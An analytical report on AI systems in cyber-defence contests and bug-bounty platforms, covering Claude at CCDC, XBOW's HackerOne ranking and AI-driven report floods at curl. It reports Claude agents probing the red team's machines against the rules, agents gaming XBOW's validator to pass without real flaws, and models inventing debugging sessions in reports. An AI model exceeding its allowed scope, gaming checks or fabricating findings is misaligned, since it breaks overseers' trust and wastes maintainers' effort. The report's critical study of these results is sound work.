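The two CCDC events tested network defence instead. According to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, each team of eight students takes over a company network, usually an even mix of Linux and Windows machines, and every team starts with the same configuration. A red team of professional hackers attacks it. The students, called blue teams, must keep services such as websites and mail servers available while setting up new services or writing security policies. Judges score how well teams detect and respond to attacks, keep services available and handle business requests, according to CRA's *21st Annual National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC)*.

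A CCDC also differs from an attack-and-defence CTF because the blue teams don't attack each other. They have no flags to find, and their work has no end point. Unlike a solved puzzle, a repaired server can fail again ten minutes later, and a defender who forgets the morning's work may undo it in the afternoon.

In the February qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which slowed it down. For the March regional, they built a more reliable tool, still limited to a text terminal but closer to what a person would see. They also assigned Claude specialised roles, such as securing the network or responding to incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. It still finished sixth of nine, and Anthropic gives no breakdown of the points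 to explain why.

Claude had advantages in both events. In the qualifier, the red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the students, so 10th of 28 probably overstates how well Claude defended. In the regional, the students also had to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude did not, because Anthropic could not reproduce the exact setup. Unlike a puzzle contest, where everyone gets the same files, a defence contest varies in difficulty with how much attention the attackers pay to each team, and the final table doesn't show this.

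### The aquarium and the drift into philosophy

One server in the regional competition played a text animation of an aquarium whenever someone logged on. A person could stop it by pressing Control-C, but Claude received each frame as more text to read, and the frames soon filled its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. As it always did when the window was full, the harness summarised the contents and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude. The summary described the fish, and the new copy did not know that it had been trying to log on to a server, and Claude never got in.

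None of this required security skill, and a test made of short, tidy tasks would be unlikely to reveal it. Because the event was long, Anthropic had Claude write a summary of its status and progress to a file when it neared its limit, so that it could continue from there. Anthropic says this generally worked well, but each summary was the starting point for the next, which let an early distraction carry over into later ones.

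Claude's failure in the qualifier was stranger. Late in the event, it stopped working and wrote a "philosophical security status" that borrowed terms from Kant, Heidegger and Sartre. The text listed a router that blocked all traffic, a website that was down and a payment system that was closed. Claude treated this state as a success, writing that "Non-access defines perfect defense." That is close to the worst possible conclusion in a contest that awards points for keeping services available. The text ended with a loop of code that only repeated a phrase about the love of lockdown once a second.

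Anthropic says it still does not entirely understand this behaviour. It compares the behaviour with two other episodes in which Claude worked for a long time without a break. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small business for about a month and had what Anthropic called an identity crisis. When two copies of Claude talked to each other at length, they tended to drift into spiritual language. The similarity in session length does not explain the behaviour. The outdated tool may also have contributed by leaving Claude with little it could usefully do.

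### What developers entered afterwards

Anthropic had not trained Claude specifically for these contests. Its account of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, describes earlier models' hacking skills as by-products of building a generally useful assistant. For Sonnet 4.5, a small research team deliberately worked on the model's ability to find and patch flaws. The entries from early 2025 therefore predate both the newer models and this change in training.

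OpenAI and Google appear to have published no comparable series of contest entries. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says its results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted. OpenAI has, however, entered live programming contests. The Decoder reports that in 2026 an OpenAI system built on a model comparable to GPT-5.6 solved five problems and won a final held by AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser. At DEF CON in August 2025, Google and Airbus ran a CTF for people working with AI, in which players could use Google's experimental security model Sec-Gemini (Google, 2025).

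People outside OpenAI entered its models in competitions. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade, report in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human field. Part of their method was pasting challenges into a chat window, as Lucas had done at first. Seven months before their paper, Claude had scored nothing in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. The contests differ, so the two results don't measure how much models improved, but a developer could no longer assume that models would do poorly in hard contests.

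Anthropic returned to the Western Regional CCDC on 27 and 28 March 2026, with 30 to 40 Claude agents under two research fellows. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) gives a detailed account from the red team's side. Claude finished fifth of nine teams, one place higher than the year before. It kept fewer services running and lost more points to attacks than most of the student teams. Qweary believes it also answered more business requests than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its answers to be nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

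Claude's worst stretch in 2026 began when the red team sent it a message suggesting that attackers might have tampered with some of its services and files. Soon afterwards its router went down. While restoring the network, the agents began to shut off their own services, apparently to remove intruders they now believed were there, and they were slow to recover. Claude also probed the red team's machines, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to speak to Anthropic's team about it. Claude had lost sight of the need to keep its services up in 2025 too, when it neglected them while writing philosophy.

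Qweary attacked these teams with his own Claude-based tool and has some incentive to tell a good story, but the fifth-place finish is on record. The letter Claude printed for the red team during the event was signed "Anthropic Opus", without a version number. The one-place rise is also weak evidence of progress, because Anthropic had offered the student teams Claude credits, some of the attackers used Claude too, and Claude again had no physical devices to defend.

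A month later, an all-Claude team competed in the national final, which began on 24 April 2026. It came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article that does not name the model version. The team ran up to 32 agents with little help from Anthropic's staff. Each of the other teams had eight students and had won its regional competition. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), the winner's own report, counts only the ten student teams.

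This time, two veteran attackers, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, concentrated on the AI team and used their own Claude Code agents against it, while their colleagues attacked the students. During a lunch break, one of Cowen's agents found that the defenders had installed new software without changing its default password. AI also strengthened the attackers elsewhere that season. The red team at the north-eastern regional named Claude its most valuable player in the closing slides, NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026), and put the bill at more than $3,000.

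Seventh place in April 2026 therefore came against stronger opposition than sixth place in March 2025, but both results are now old. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in late 2026 are several releases newer, but that range measured attack. It did not show whether they can keep a network running for two days while people try to break it, and the national final, which tests this, takes place only once a year.

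## XBOW's climb to the top of HackerOne's ranking

Unlike a yearly contest, a bug-bounty platform is open every day, and its targets are products that people use. XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, ran its AI system, also called XBOW, against companies with programmes on HackerOne. On 24 June 2025 it announced that the system had reached first place in the platform's US ranking. The rank was genuine, but HackerOne's scoring favours many valid reports over a few important ones, and by XBOW's own figures, programmes had accepted only about half of the reports they had ruled on.

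### From training exercises to live products

XBOW first tested its system on public exercises. In July 2024 its founder reported in *Introducing XBOW* (de Moor, 2024) that the system had solved 75% of 543 web-security exercises from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab. He did not name the underlying model. To avoid training-data contamination, XBOW also paid outside penetration-testing firms to write new exercises. It gave the firms a list of the kinds of flaw to cover and left the design to them (XBOW, 2024). They produced 104 challenges, each with a flag, and the system solved 85% of them.

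XBOW hired five professional testers and gave them 40 hours on the same challenges. The most senior, Federico Muttis, with more than 20 years of experience, also solved 85%, and the next best solved 59%. Together, the five solved 87.5%, or 91 challenges, compared with about 88 for the system. The system took 28 minutes, but XBOW did not report how many copies of the agent ran at once or what they cost, so this figure measures elapsed time, not total work. *Mako* (2026), which describes a later agent, counts 45 easy challenges, 51 medium and 8 hard. Muttis beat the system on the hard ones, but with only eight of them, a single challenge changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

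XBOW published the challenges in November 2024, and they became a static benchmark like those they were meant to improve on. By May 2026 several agents had scored between 78% and 99% on them, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), which comes from the maker of one of the agents. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) warns that the set cannot replace real penetration testing, where testers must also find targets, stay within an agreed scope and deal with defences that adapt.

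XBOW next tested its agent on open-source software, with real rather than planted flaws. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) described the method in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. XBOW's researchers collected about 25 million entries from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and used popularity figures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out realistic web applications. They gave the agent the source code, which makes flaws easier to find, and had it attack each application 100 times for each of up to four kinds of flaw. By August 2025 the company had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. The hardest step to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

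These applications were still smaller and simpler than most companies' production systems, and an outside attacker usually has no source code. On HackerOne, the agent could examine live products only from the outside, and companies would judge its reports.

### How the system chose and searched its targets

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a start-up could afford to test. XBOW's June 2025 announcement, *The Road to Top 1*, describes the software that narrowed them down.

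XBOW began with each programme's scope and rules, which companies write for human readers in no fixed format. Language models extracted the permitted domains, and staff corrected some of the results by hand. This went wrong at least once, when a programme that did not allow "automatic scanners" removed XBOW. The software then searched for each domain's subdomains, since a programme's scope may include hundreds of them. It scored every site on factors such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the technology in use and the presence of a firewall. XBOW said it aimed to find the targets with the best return on its investment.

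Large companies often keep many near-identical copies of a site for testing, and a flaw in one is probably in the others too. XBOW grouped such copies so that it could concentrate on one from each group. It used SimHash, which reduces a text to a short string of bits. An ordinary hash changes completely when one letter of the text changes, but SimHash gives similar texts similar strings, so software can recognise near-identical pages by counting the bits that differ. XBOW also took a screenshot of each site and applied image hashes, which do the same for pictures and can match pages that look alike even if their code differs.

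In March 2026, *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) explained that a coordinating program divides the search for flaws into hundreds of narrow tasks and gives each to a short-lived agent. Every agent starts afresh, so it can't inherit another's mistakes the way Claude did in the CCDC when it read a summary about fish. The June 2025 version may have been organised differently. XBOW's announcement doesn't name its models, but *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) states that until August 2025 the system performed best with a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

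Any finding then went to a validator, a separate check on whether the flaw was real.

### Why a model's word is not enough

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works at XBOW, spent most of his Black Hat talk on this last step. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes his advice "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

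His argument rests on base rates. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those who test positive are ill. Exploitable flaws are rare too, so a model that is usually right about whether a flaw exists can still produce mostly false alarms. Repeated attempts make this worse, because an agent that attacks an application 400 times, with a checker that wrongly passes 1% of failures, will produce about four false findings for that application.

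Letting the model run commands does not solve the problem. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent made a mistake with quotation marks and read a password file on its own machine, though it seemed to have read the one on the target.

XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence that ordinary, non-AI code can check. The most reliable evidence is a long random string, planted where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got in, because it could hardly have guessed it. CTF flags work the same way, and the method worked for the Docker Hub tests, where XBOW controlled the software. It does not work on HackerOne, because the company that owns the product would have to plant the string.

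XBOW can check for cross-site scripting without the site owner's help. This flaw lets an attacker use a site to deliver a script to a visitor, whose browser runs it as if it came from the site itself. The agent submits a web address meant to trigger the flaw, with a script that should only display an agreed message. The validator opens the address in a browser that runs without a screen and checks that the message appears and that the page displaying it belongs to the target. If the page only prints the script as text, the script doesn't run and the validator rejects the finding.

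Even this check needed several repairs, because the agents found ways to pass it without finding a flaw. In one version, XBOW forgot to verify the type of address the agent supplied, and the agent sent one that produced the message without any help from the target. In another, XBOW had switched off a browser protection that keeps websites apart, and the agent exploited this.

Dolan-Gavitt was less cautious in June 2025 when, posting as moyix in the Hacker News discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, he argued that exploits are hard evidence a language model can't fake. His own slides contain three examples of models faking them. A fairer claim is that exploits make faking harder, and that each trick works only until someone corrects the validator.

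Validators also have limits that can't be fixed. Some products deliberately let users read any file, so showing that a file can be read doesn't prove there is a flaw. Some flaws are difficult to check for automatically because they depend on what an application is meant to allow, such as whether one customer should be able to see another's invoice. For several serious kinds of flaw on live sites, including those that let an attacker read files or run commands on the server, XBOW relied on rules of thumb that let through more false findings.

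This explains why the company has given different error rates. It promised zero false positives in the title of the Black Hat talk. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor said the rate ranged from 0% to 10%, depending on the kind of flaw. In August 2025, he and Ziegler reported that the rate in tests for file-reading flaws was 18% with older models and zero with GPT-5, though GPT-5 sometimes found cross-site scripting "flaws" that the validator wrongly accepted. XBOW called a later webinar *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* but promised "near-zero" false positives in its description.

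### What became of about 1,060 reports

The announcement of June 2025 put the number of submissions at nearly 1,060 and gave the status of most of them.

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The programme accepted the flaw and fixed it |
| Triaged | 303 | The programme accepted the flaw but had not fixed it |
| Duplicate | 208 | The programme already knew of the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The programme saw nothing that it needed to act on |
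| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid, or XBOW withdrew it |
| New | 33 | Not yet examined |
| Pending | 125 | Under review |

These add up to 1,044, so XBOW left about 16 reports unexplained. Programmes had not yet decided on 158 of the 1,044. They had accepted 433 (130 + 303) of the other 886, or 48.9%.

In the same post, XBOW wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real security issue. That can't be true, because by XBOW's own figures, programmes had closed 209 reports as informative and had not finished with another 158. De Moor said instead, in CyberScoop, that XBOW had validated every bug it reported. That may be true, since a flaw can pass XBOW's own checks and still not interest the company that owns the product.

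The 49% measures how often XBOW gave a programme new information that it wanted. It understates how often the flaws were real, because duplicates are usually real flaws. Counting them as correct raises the rate to 641 of 886, or 72%. XBOW also explained that many reports marked informative went to programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw or flaws in other companies' software. Some of these findings were presumably correct, but hunters are supposed to read the exclusions first, and XBOW had both software and staff to do that.

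Only 130 of the 886 decided reports (15%) had led to a fix. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which had acknowledged the flaws but not fixed them.

XBOW added that programme owners had rated the submissions of the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. The total, 885, is about twice the number of XBOW's reports that programmes had ever accepted. Many of the ratings must be for reports that programmes had rejected or not yet judged, so XBOW may have found fewer than 54 critical flaws.

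Results also varied widely between companies. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion found that 22 of 24 closed reports at Walt Disney were valid, but only 3 of 43 at AT&T. Others suggested that fewer skilled people had searched Disney's programme because it paid no bounties, whereas AT&T did pay and had a longer list of exclusions. A hunter's overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on which programmes they choose.

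### What HackerOne's reputation score rewards

HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation, a running total of points. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out the main rules:

- A report earns 7 points when a programme triages it, and loses them again if the programme later closes it as anything other than resolved.
- A duplicate can earn 2 points if the original report leads to a fix.
- An informative report earns nothing and costs nothing.
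- A report that the programme marks as not applicable costs 5 points, unless the hunter withdraws it, and spam costs 10.
- A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on its size compared with that programme's usual payments.

If these rules applied unchanged in June 2025, XBOW's 433 accepted reports earned up to 433 × 7 = 3,031 points before bounties. The total may have been somewhat lower, because reports to HackerOne's most basic disclosure programmes earn no points. XBOW's 209 informative reports did not lower its score, although staff at the companies had to read them. A specialist who found 40 serious flaws and received a bounty in the highest class for each would have earned 40 × (7 + 50) = 2,280 points.

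Reports to disclosure programmes, which don't pay bounties, also count towards the ranking. More than half of XBOW's 303 triaged reports came from these programmes, so they made up at least 152 of its 433 accepted reports, or 35%. People who live on bounties have little reason to work on such programmes, so more of the easy flaws remain. HackerOne awards bounty points by comparing a payment only with the same programme's average, so a generous payment from a company that usually pays little earns as much reputation as one from a company that pays a lot.

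HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* says that the score, which favours volume, "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and introduces two averages to complement it. Signal is the average reputation per report, and impact is the average reputation per bounty, on a scale up to 50. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW's score was around 17, which evidently refers to impact. That is just above the 15 points given for a bounty slightly below a programme's average. A separate ranking, described in HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard*, multiplies reputation by a hunter's percentiles for signal and impact, so volume alone is not enough to rank highly.

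XBOW's first place in June 2025 was in the US ranking. According to HackerOne's *Announcing new leaderboards*, country rankings include only hunters who choose to state a country in their profile. On 18 August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had reached first place globally for the second quarter, and concluded that "an AI can indeed perform at the highest level of security research". He did not explain why the ranking for a quarter that ended in June had changed in August. He also did not specify whether XBOW led all hunters or only the companies and groups, which HackerOne began to list separately around that time.

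Ranking first worldwide is a greater feat than ranking first in one country, and it is hard to do with bad reports. But reputation depends mostly on the number of reports, so the ranking is weak evidence of ability at the highest level of research, where an expert may take months to find one flaw.

### How autonomous the system was

XBOW describes its product as a fully autonomous tester that needs no human input. But on HackerOne, people curated the scopes, chose the system's targets and reviewed every report before submission. De Moor also told CyberScoop that engineers step in to adjust the system when a task takes more than 100 attempts.

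HackerOne required the review. Its February 2025 rules, published in *Welcome, Hackbots*, forbid hacking agents to operate fully autonomously "yet" and require human experts to investigate, validate and confirm each potential flaw before they submit it. XBOW's accounts make the review sound lighter. In a March 2026 article, Ziegler listed the HackerOne submissions among several achievements and added, "No human in the loop for any of it." Later in the article, he wrote that staff checked the reports for compliance and took no part in finding or exploiting flaws.

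The two statements are consistent only if "the loop" means discovery and exploitation, and on that narrower reading the claim is credible. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins, who had no obvious reason to flatter XBOW, praised its validators as a possible answer to AI's false findings. No critic has shown that people found the flaws. The claim does not cover the quality of the submissions. XBOW didn't disclose how many findings its reviewers discarded, so the agent's own acceptance rate could be well below 49%. The 245 reports that ended as informative or not applicable suggest that the reviewers were not very strict, but the reports don't show how many findings they discarded.

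Ziegler also used the record to dispute the *International AI Safety Report*, which had found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The HackerOne reports are poor evidence on that point, since hunters normally stop once they have proven a flaw, and Ziegler concedes that XBOW works within an agreed scope and does not run complete attacks. His better evidence is a single case in which the system started from a minor flaw and worked through 48 steps until it could reconstruct a file from the server.

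### The critics' case and XBOW's replies

The harshest published criticism is *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who was building a competing company. According to the essay, XBOW's profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, which is good for a hobbyist but well below what professionals earn. That averages under $93 per accepted report, even assuming that programmes accepted none after June 2025. The essay also cites a colleague's finding that cross-site scripting produced 90% of XBOW's score, and notes that most of the programmes paid no bounties and that a person checked every report.

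The 90% figure is second-hand, and outsiders can't verify it because most of XBOW's reports are hidden. It is plausible, though, because cross-site scripting, the flaw that XBOW's validators handle best on live sites, made up 52% of the Docker Hub findings in Dolan-Gavitt's breakdown. Casey Ellis, the founder of HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such systems find differ widely in severity but are easy to test for and to confirm automatically. Prins added that AI tools did well on volume but not yet on business impact, because only someone who understands the purpose of a company's workflow can see a flaw in it.

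De Moor rejected the suggestion that XBOW found only simple bugs and promised to publish harder ones. The announcement had already mentioned a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' remote-access software, that affected more than 2,000 machines. Such examples show that the system could sometimes find important flaws, but not how often it did. A breakdown of XBOW's accepted HackerOne reports by kind and severity would show that, but the company has not published one.

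The essay's broadest argument is that companies would fill the top places if AI had really overtaken human hunters, but freelancers still led the rankings in 2026, even though models had improved greatly. XBOW had stopped competing for the top place in August 2025, however, and a company that can sell its system to customers may not bother with bounties, which weakens this inference. De Moor acknowledged to CyberScoop that the bounties brought in less than the computing cost.

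One commenter on Hacker News drew a more useful conclusion from the same facts. The internet is full of ordinary flaws that experts don't want to spend time on, so a tool that finds them cheaply and with few false alarms would have a large market. The commenter also said that the ranking didn't make XBOW the best bug hunter in the United States, and that most programmes on HackerOne pay too little to attract the top talent.

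### After the ranking

In his August 2025 announcement, Waisman also said that XBOW was stepping back from HackerOne, though it would still use the platform to try out experimental features. He considered it "decisively answered" whether an autonomous system could match a human hacker, and argued that XBOW does more good when a company runs it before releasing a product. The move also made commercial sense, because XBOW already had the publicity, and paying customers were a better business than bounties that did not cover the cost of finding the bugs.

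That same month, XBOW replaced its Sonnet and Gemini combination with OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had judged GPT-5 no better at hacking than its predecessor o3, but in XBOW's harness the pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. De Moor and Ziegler also repeated XBOW's live Black Hat demonstration from a week earlier, using HackerOne targets and the same agent. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. However, this was one short run, and it counted successful attacks rather than reports that programmes accepted.

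Later results come mostly from a benchmark that XBOW built from old versions of open-source applications with known flaws. In April 2026, Ziegler's *GPT-5.5: Mythos-Like Hacking, Open To All* (2026) reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of these flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. The 40% doesn't match GPT-5's earlier pass rate of 79%, so XBOW had probably changed the test. GPT-5.5 did so well when given the source code that Ziegler declared that version of the benchmark dead.

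*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. If the benchmark was the same, it missed about 10%, level with GPT-5.5. XBOW rated the model as excellent at reading code but less good at confirming that a flaw was exploitable. Its results suffered more when it lost access to the running site than when it lost the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. It also sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not match the exact wording of its instructions. At equal cost, it was not the best choice. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that other security companies also got the best results when they paired such models with experienced researchers.

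In June 2026, XBOW added GPT-5.5 to its product, as Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*. The miss rates for the 2026 models are much lower than any XBOW could have shown in June 2025, but XBOW built the test behind them, chose the flaws and ran the scoring.

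## Bug-bounty programmes after XBOW

After XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025, AI made flaws much easier for everyone else to find too. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by the platform's vice-president of operations. Checking reports remained slow, so platforms and programmes changed who may submit, whom they rank together and what they accept. As a result, a high rank is weaker evidence of skill than it was in June 2025.

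### Separate rankings for companies

In August 2025, HackerOne split its ranking into separate listings for individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives", a change announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, a company competes through one account with a business label. The ranking shows individuals by default, and viewers can switch to businesses or both.

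HackerOne separates the two lists by legal status, not by the use of AI. It has no separate registration for AI agents, and people who hunt alone or with friends count as individuals whatever software they run. In July 2026 the security newsletter tl;dr sec described an autonomous hacking agent that two researchers, Joseph Thacker and JD, had built with Claude Code. If they submit its findings from their personal accounts, the findings count in the individual ranking. That ranking is therefore not a human baseline, and comparing the two lists does not compare people with AI.

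HackerOne still requires a person to validate each finding before submission. Its *Code of Conduct* bans fully autonomous agents, omitting the "yet" that qualified the ban in the February 2025 rules. Operators of misused agents may face sanctions. They may keep the bounties, but they are responsible for whatever their software does.

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in effect since 11 May 2026, set further conditions for companies. They must identify themselves as businesses and answer for everyone who uses their account. Without permission, they may not train models on data from the platform, use HackerOne's name in a press release or publicise their participation in a customer's programme. These terms make it harder for a developer to use the platform for free training data and advertising. They may also leave outsiders with less information about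 how AI entrants perform.

### What FireCompass got for $5,000 a month

One later entrant, FireCompass (2026), did publish a detailed record. The company, which sells automated attack testing, ran an agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026 with a computing budget of about $5,000 a month. The agent combined the company's own small models with several leading models that it doesn't name. It came third in the US ranking for the second quarter, and in mid-July it was second, ahead of XBOW, in a ranking for critical flaws. Both lists covered only businesses and web applications in the United States, so FireCompass is wrong to claim that its agents reached "the world's top three".

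In the second quarter, FireCompass filed 150 reports. Programmes accepted 19, marked 58 as duplicates, 49 as informative and 6 as not applicable, and had not decided on the other 18. They accepted 14% of the decided reports, compared with 49% for XBOW a year earlier. Duplicates made up 44% of decided reports, nearly twice XBOW's share. The companies tested different programmes, so these figures don't show that FireCompass had the worse agent. The rise in duplicates is consistent with more people on the platform running similar tools on the same targets.

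Nineteen accepted reports, plus whatever points the duplicates earned, were enough for third place, which suggests that few businesses were competing. The computing cost was about $790 per accepted report (3 × $5,000 ÷ 19), excluding the wages of the people who reviewed the reports.

FireCompass says that speed, rather than skill, held its agent back. It paid for one shift of human reviewers a day, and findings waited in their queue while competitors reported the same flaws. If all 58 duplicates were real flaws, 77 of the 150 reports were correct, and three quarters of those arrived too late. The explanation is plausible, but FireCompass gives no waiting times, and some programmes may have known about the flaws for months. Flaws that several hunters find are also probably easier to find, so 58 duplicates are weaker evidence of skill than 58 original discoveries would be.

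### How curl ended its bounty

curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data, and it runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented the effect of AI on its security reports in unusual detail. In September 2025, curl received three or four reports a week through HackerOne. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, and each took from a few hours to several days and usually occupied more than one person, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Most did not describe a real security problem.

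Many of the bad reports came from AI. One example in Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session showing a crash. In a May 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), Stenberg announced that he would ban anyone who submitted such reports and said that curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help.

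curl received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026, bringing its total for the year to 20, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. It stopped paying bounties at the end of that month and left HackerOne. It returned to HackerOne in March because handling reports on GitHub had not worked well enough, but it did not restore the payments.

AI had also become useful to curl by then. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which draws on an interview with the Swedish news site etn.se, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a post from May 2026, Stenberg credited the AI tools AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security with 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. curl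 thus received good and bad AI-assisted reports over the same months. People used different tools and took different amounts of care, and a bounty gave careless users a reason to submit whatever their chatbot wrote.

The invented reports had almost disappeared by April 2026. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all involved AI, and the share that were confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. Better models are probably the main reason for the improvement, though ending the bounty may have helped. HackerOne's own surge began in February, after more advanced models were released, and maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

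A confirmation rate of 15–16% still means that about 85% of reports did not describe a vulnerability. Many of these identified an ordinary bug instead, as did about 43% of all curl's reports across 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). If the April confirmation rate was typical of the year, roughly four reports in ten identified neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug.

The same post shows how much an AI's apparent accuracy depends on this distinction. In late October, curl signed up for a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't disclose which model the service uses. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs and dismissed three as not bugs at all. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would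 have created the vulnerability it warned about. Overall, 91% of the findings identified real defects, but only 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the findings a year earlier.

### Why better reports made triage harder

A maintainer can quickly disprove a report about an invented function by searching for it. A detailed report with working code that triggers a real defect takes longer to assess, because the maintainer has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the defect. AI models are still poor at that judgement. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that they often combine options that no real application would use. Their reports also run to hundreds of lines, even when the problem is simple.

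| Date | Reports to curl | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Paid for valid reports |
| January 2026 | 20 in the first weeks | Ended the bounty |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Spent most of its lead developer's time on reports |
| July 2026 | None accepted | Closed for the month |
| October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Moved minor reports into public view |

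If each report takes three hours of work, at the low end of Stenberg's range, the load in September 2025 was about 10 hours a week. Ten reports a day would take 210 hours a week, or 30 hours from each of seven maintainers. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that he spent most of that week sorting the reports.

curl can't simply ignore minor flaws. If it refuses to register a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, the finder can appeal and another organisation will register it. Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked people to post reports of low or medium severity on its public GitHub page, where anyone can help to assess them. More than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Attackers can read the page too, a risk the project accepts only for flaws that would do limited damage.

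Other programmes tightened their rules for reports. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, received more than 30 reports in about a month over the winter holidays, many of them poor. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the project now requires reporters to have averaged at least one reputation point per report. Since 19 February, people with no record have had to contact its security team through a chat channel instead. GitHub now asks for a working demonstration of each flaw and has changed how it rewards reports that lead to a fix but don't show a significant security risk.

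Bugcrowd says its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks, even after it excluded legitimate reports from traditional hunters. It reviews accounts after ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend them for 30 days if the cause is unchecked AI output. It also traced some of the increase to security firms that sent thin reports from multiple fake accounts and used the verdicts of Bugcrowd's staff as free expert labels to train their AI systems.

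In response, HackerOne now uses its own AI agents to close clear spam, duplicates and other simple cases, which make up close to half of all reports. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on such cases, and a person reviews the closure if the hunter objects. If reports have risen to 2.3 times the previous year's volume and agents handle half, human analysts still have about 15% more reports than before, and harder ones on average. Since the summer of 2026, people have also had to verify their identity before reporting to a paying programme. HackerOne seems to be keeping up. In October 2026 it processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier and validated 92% of new critical ones within 24 hours.

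XBOW led HackerOne's ranking in summer 2025, so Lee's timeline can't be right to describe January 2026 as a "human-only submission era". The description also makes the change in February look more sudden than it was. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne* cites HackerOne figures for March 2026 of 46,947 submissions, about a quarter of them valid, which is a lower share than the faster processing might suggest.

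### How this changes a ranking

When many people run similar tools, luck and speed decide who gets the credit for easy flaws. Suppose ten hunters search the same code independently, and only the first to report a flaw earns full credit. If each has a 50% chance of finding an easy flaw, they file five reports of it on average, and about four are duplicates. If each has a 2% chance of finding a hard flaw, they file 0.2 reports of it on average, and fewer than one report in ten is a duplicate. Agents built on the same models probably find the same flaws more often than independent hunters would, which makes duplicates more common.

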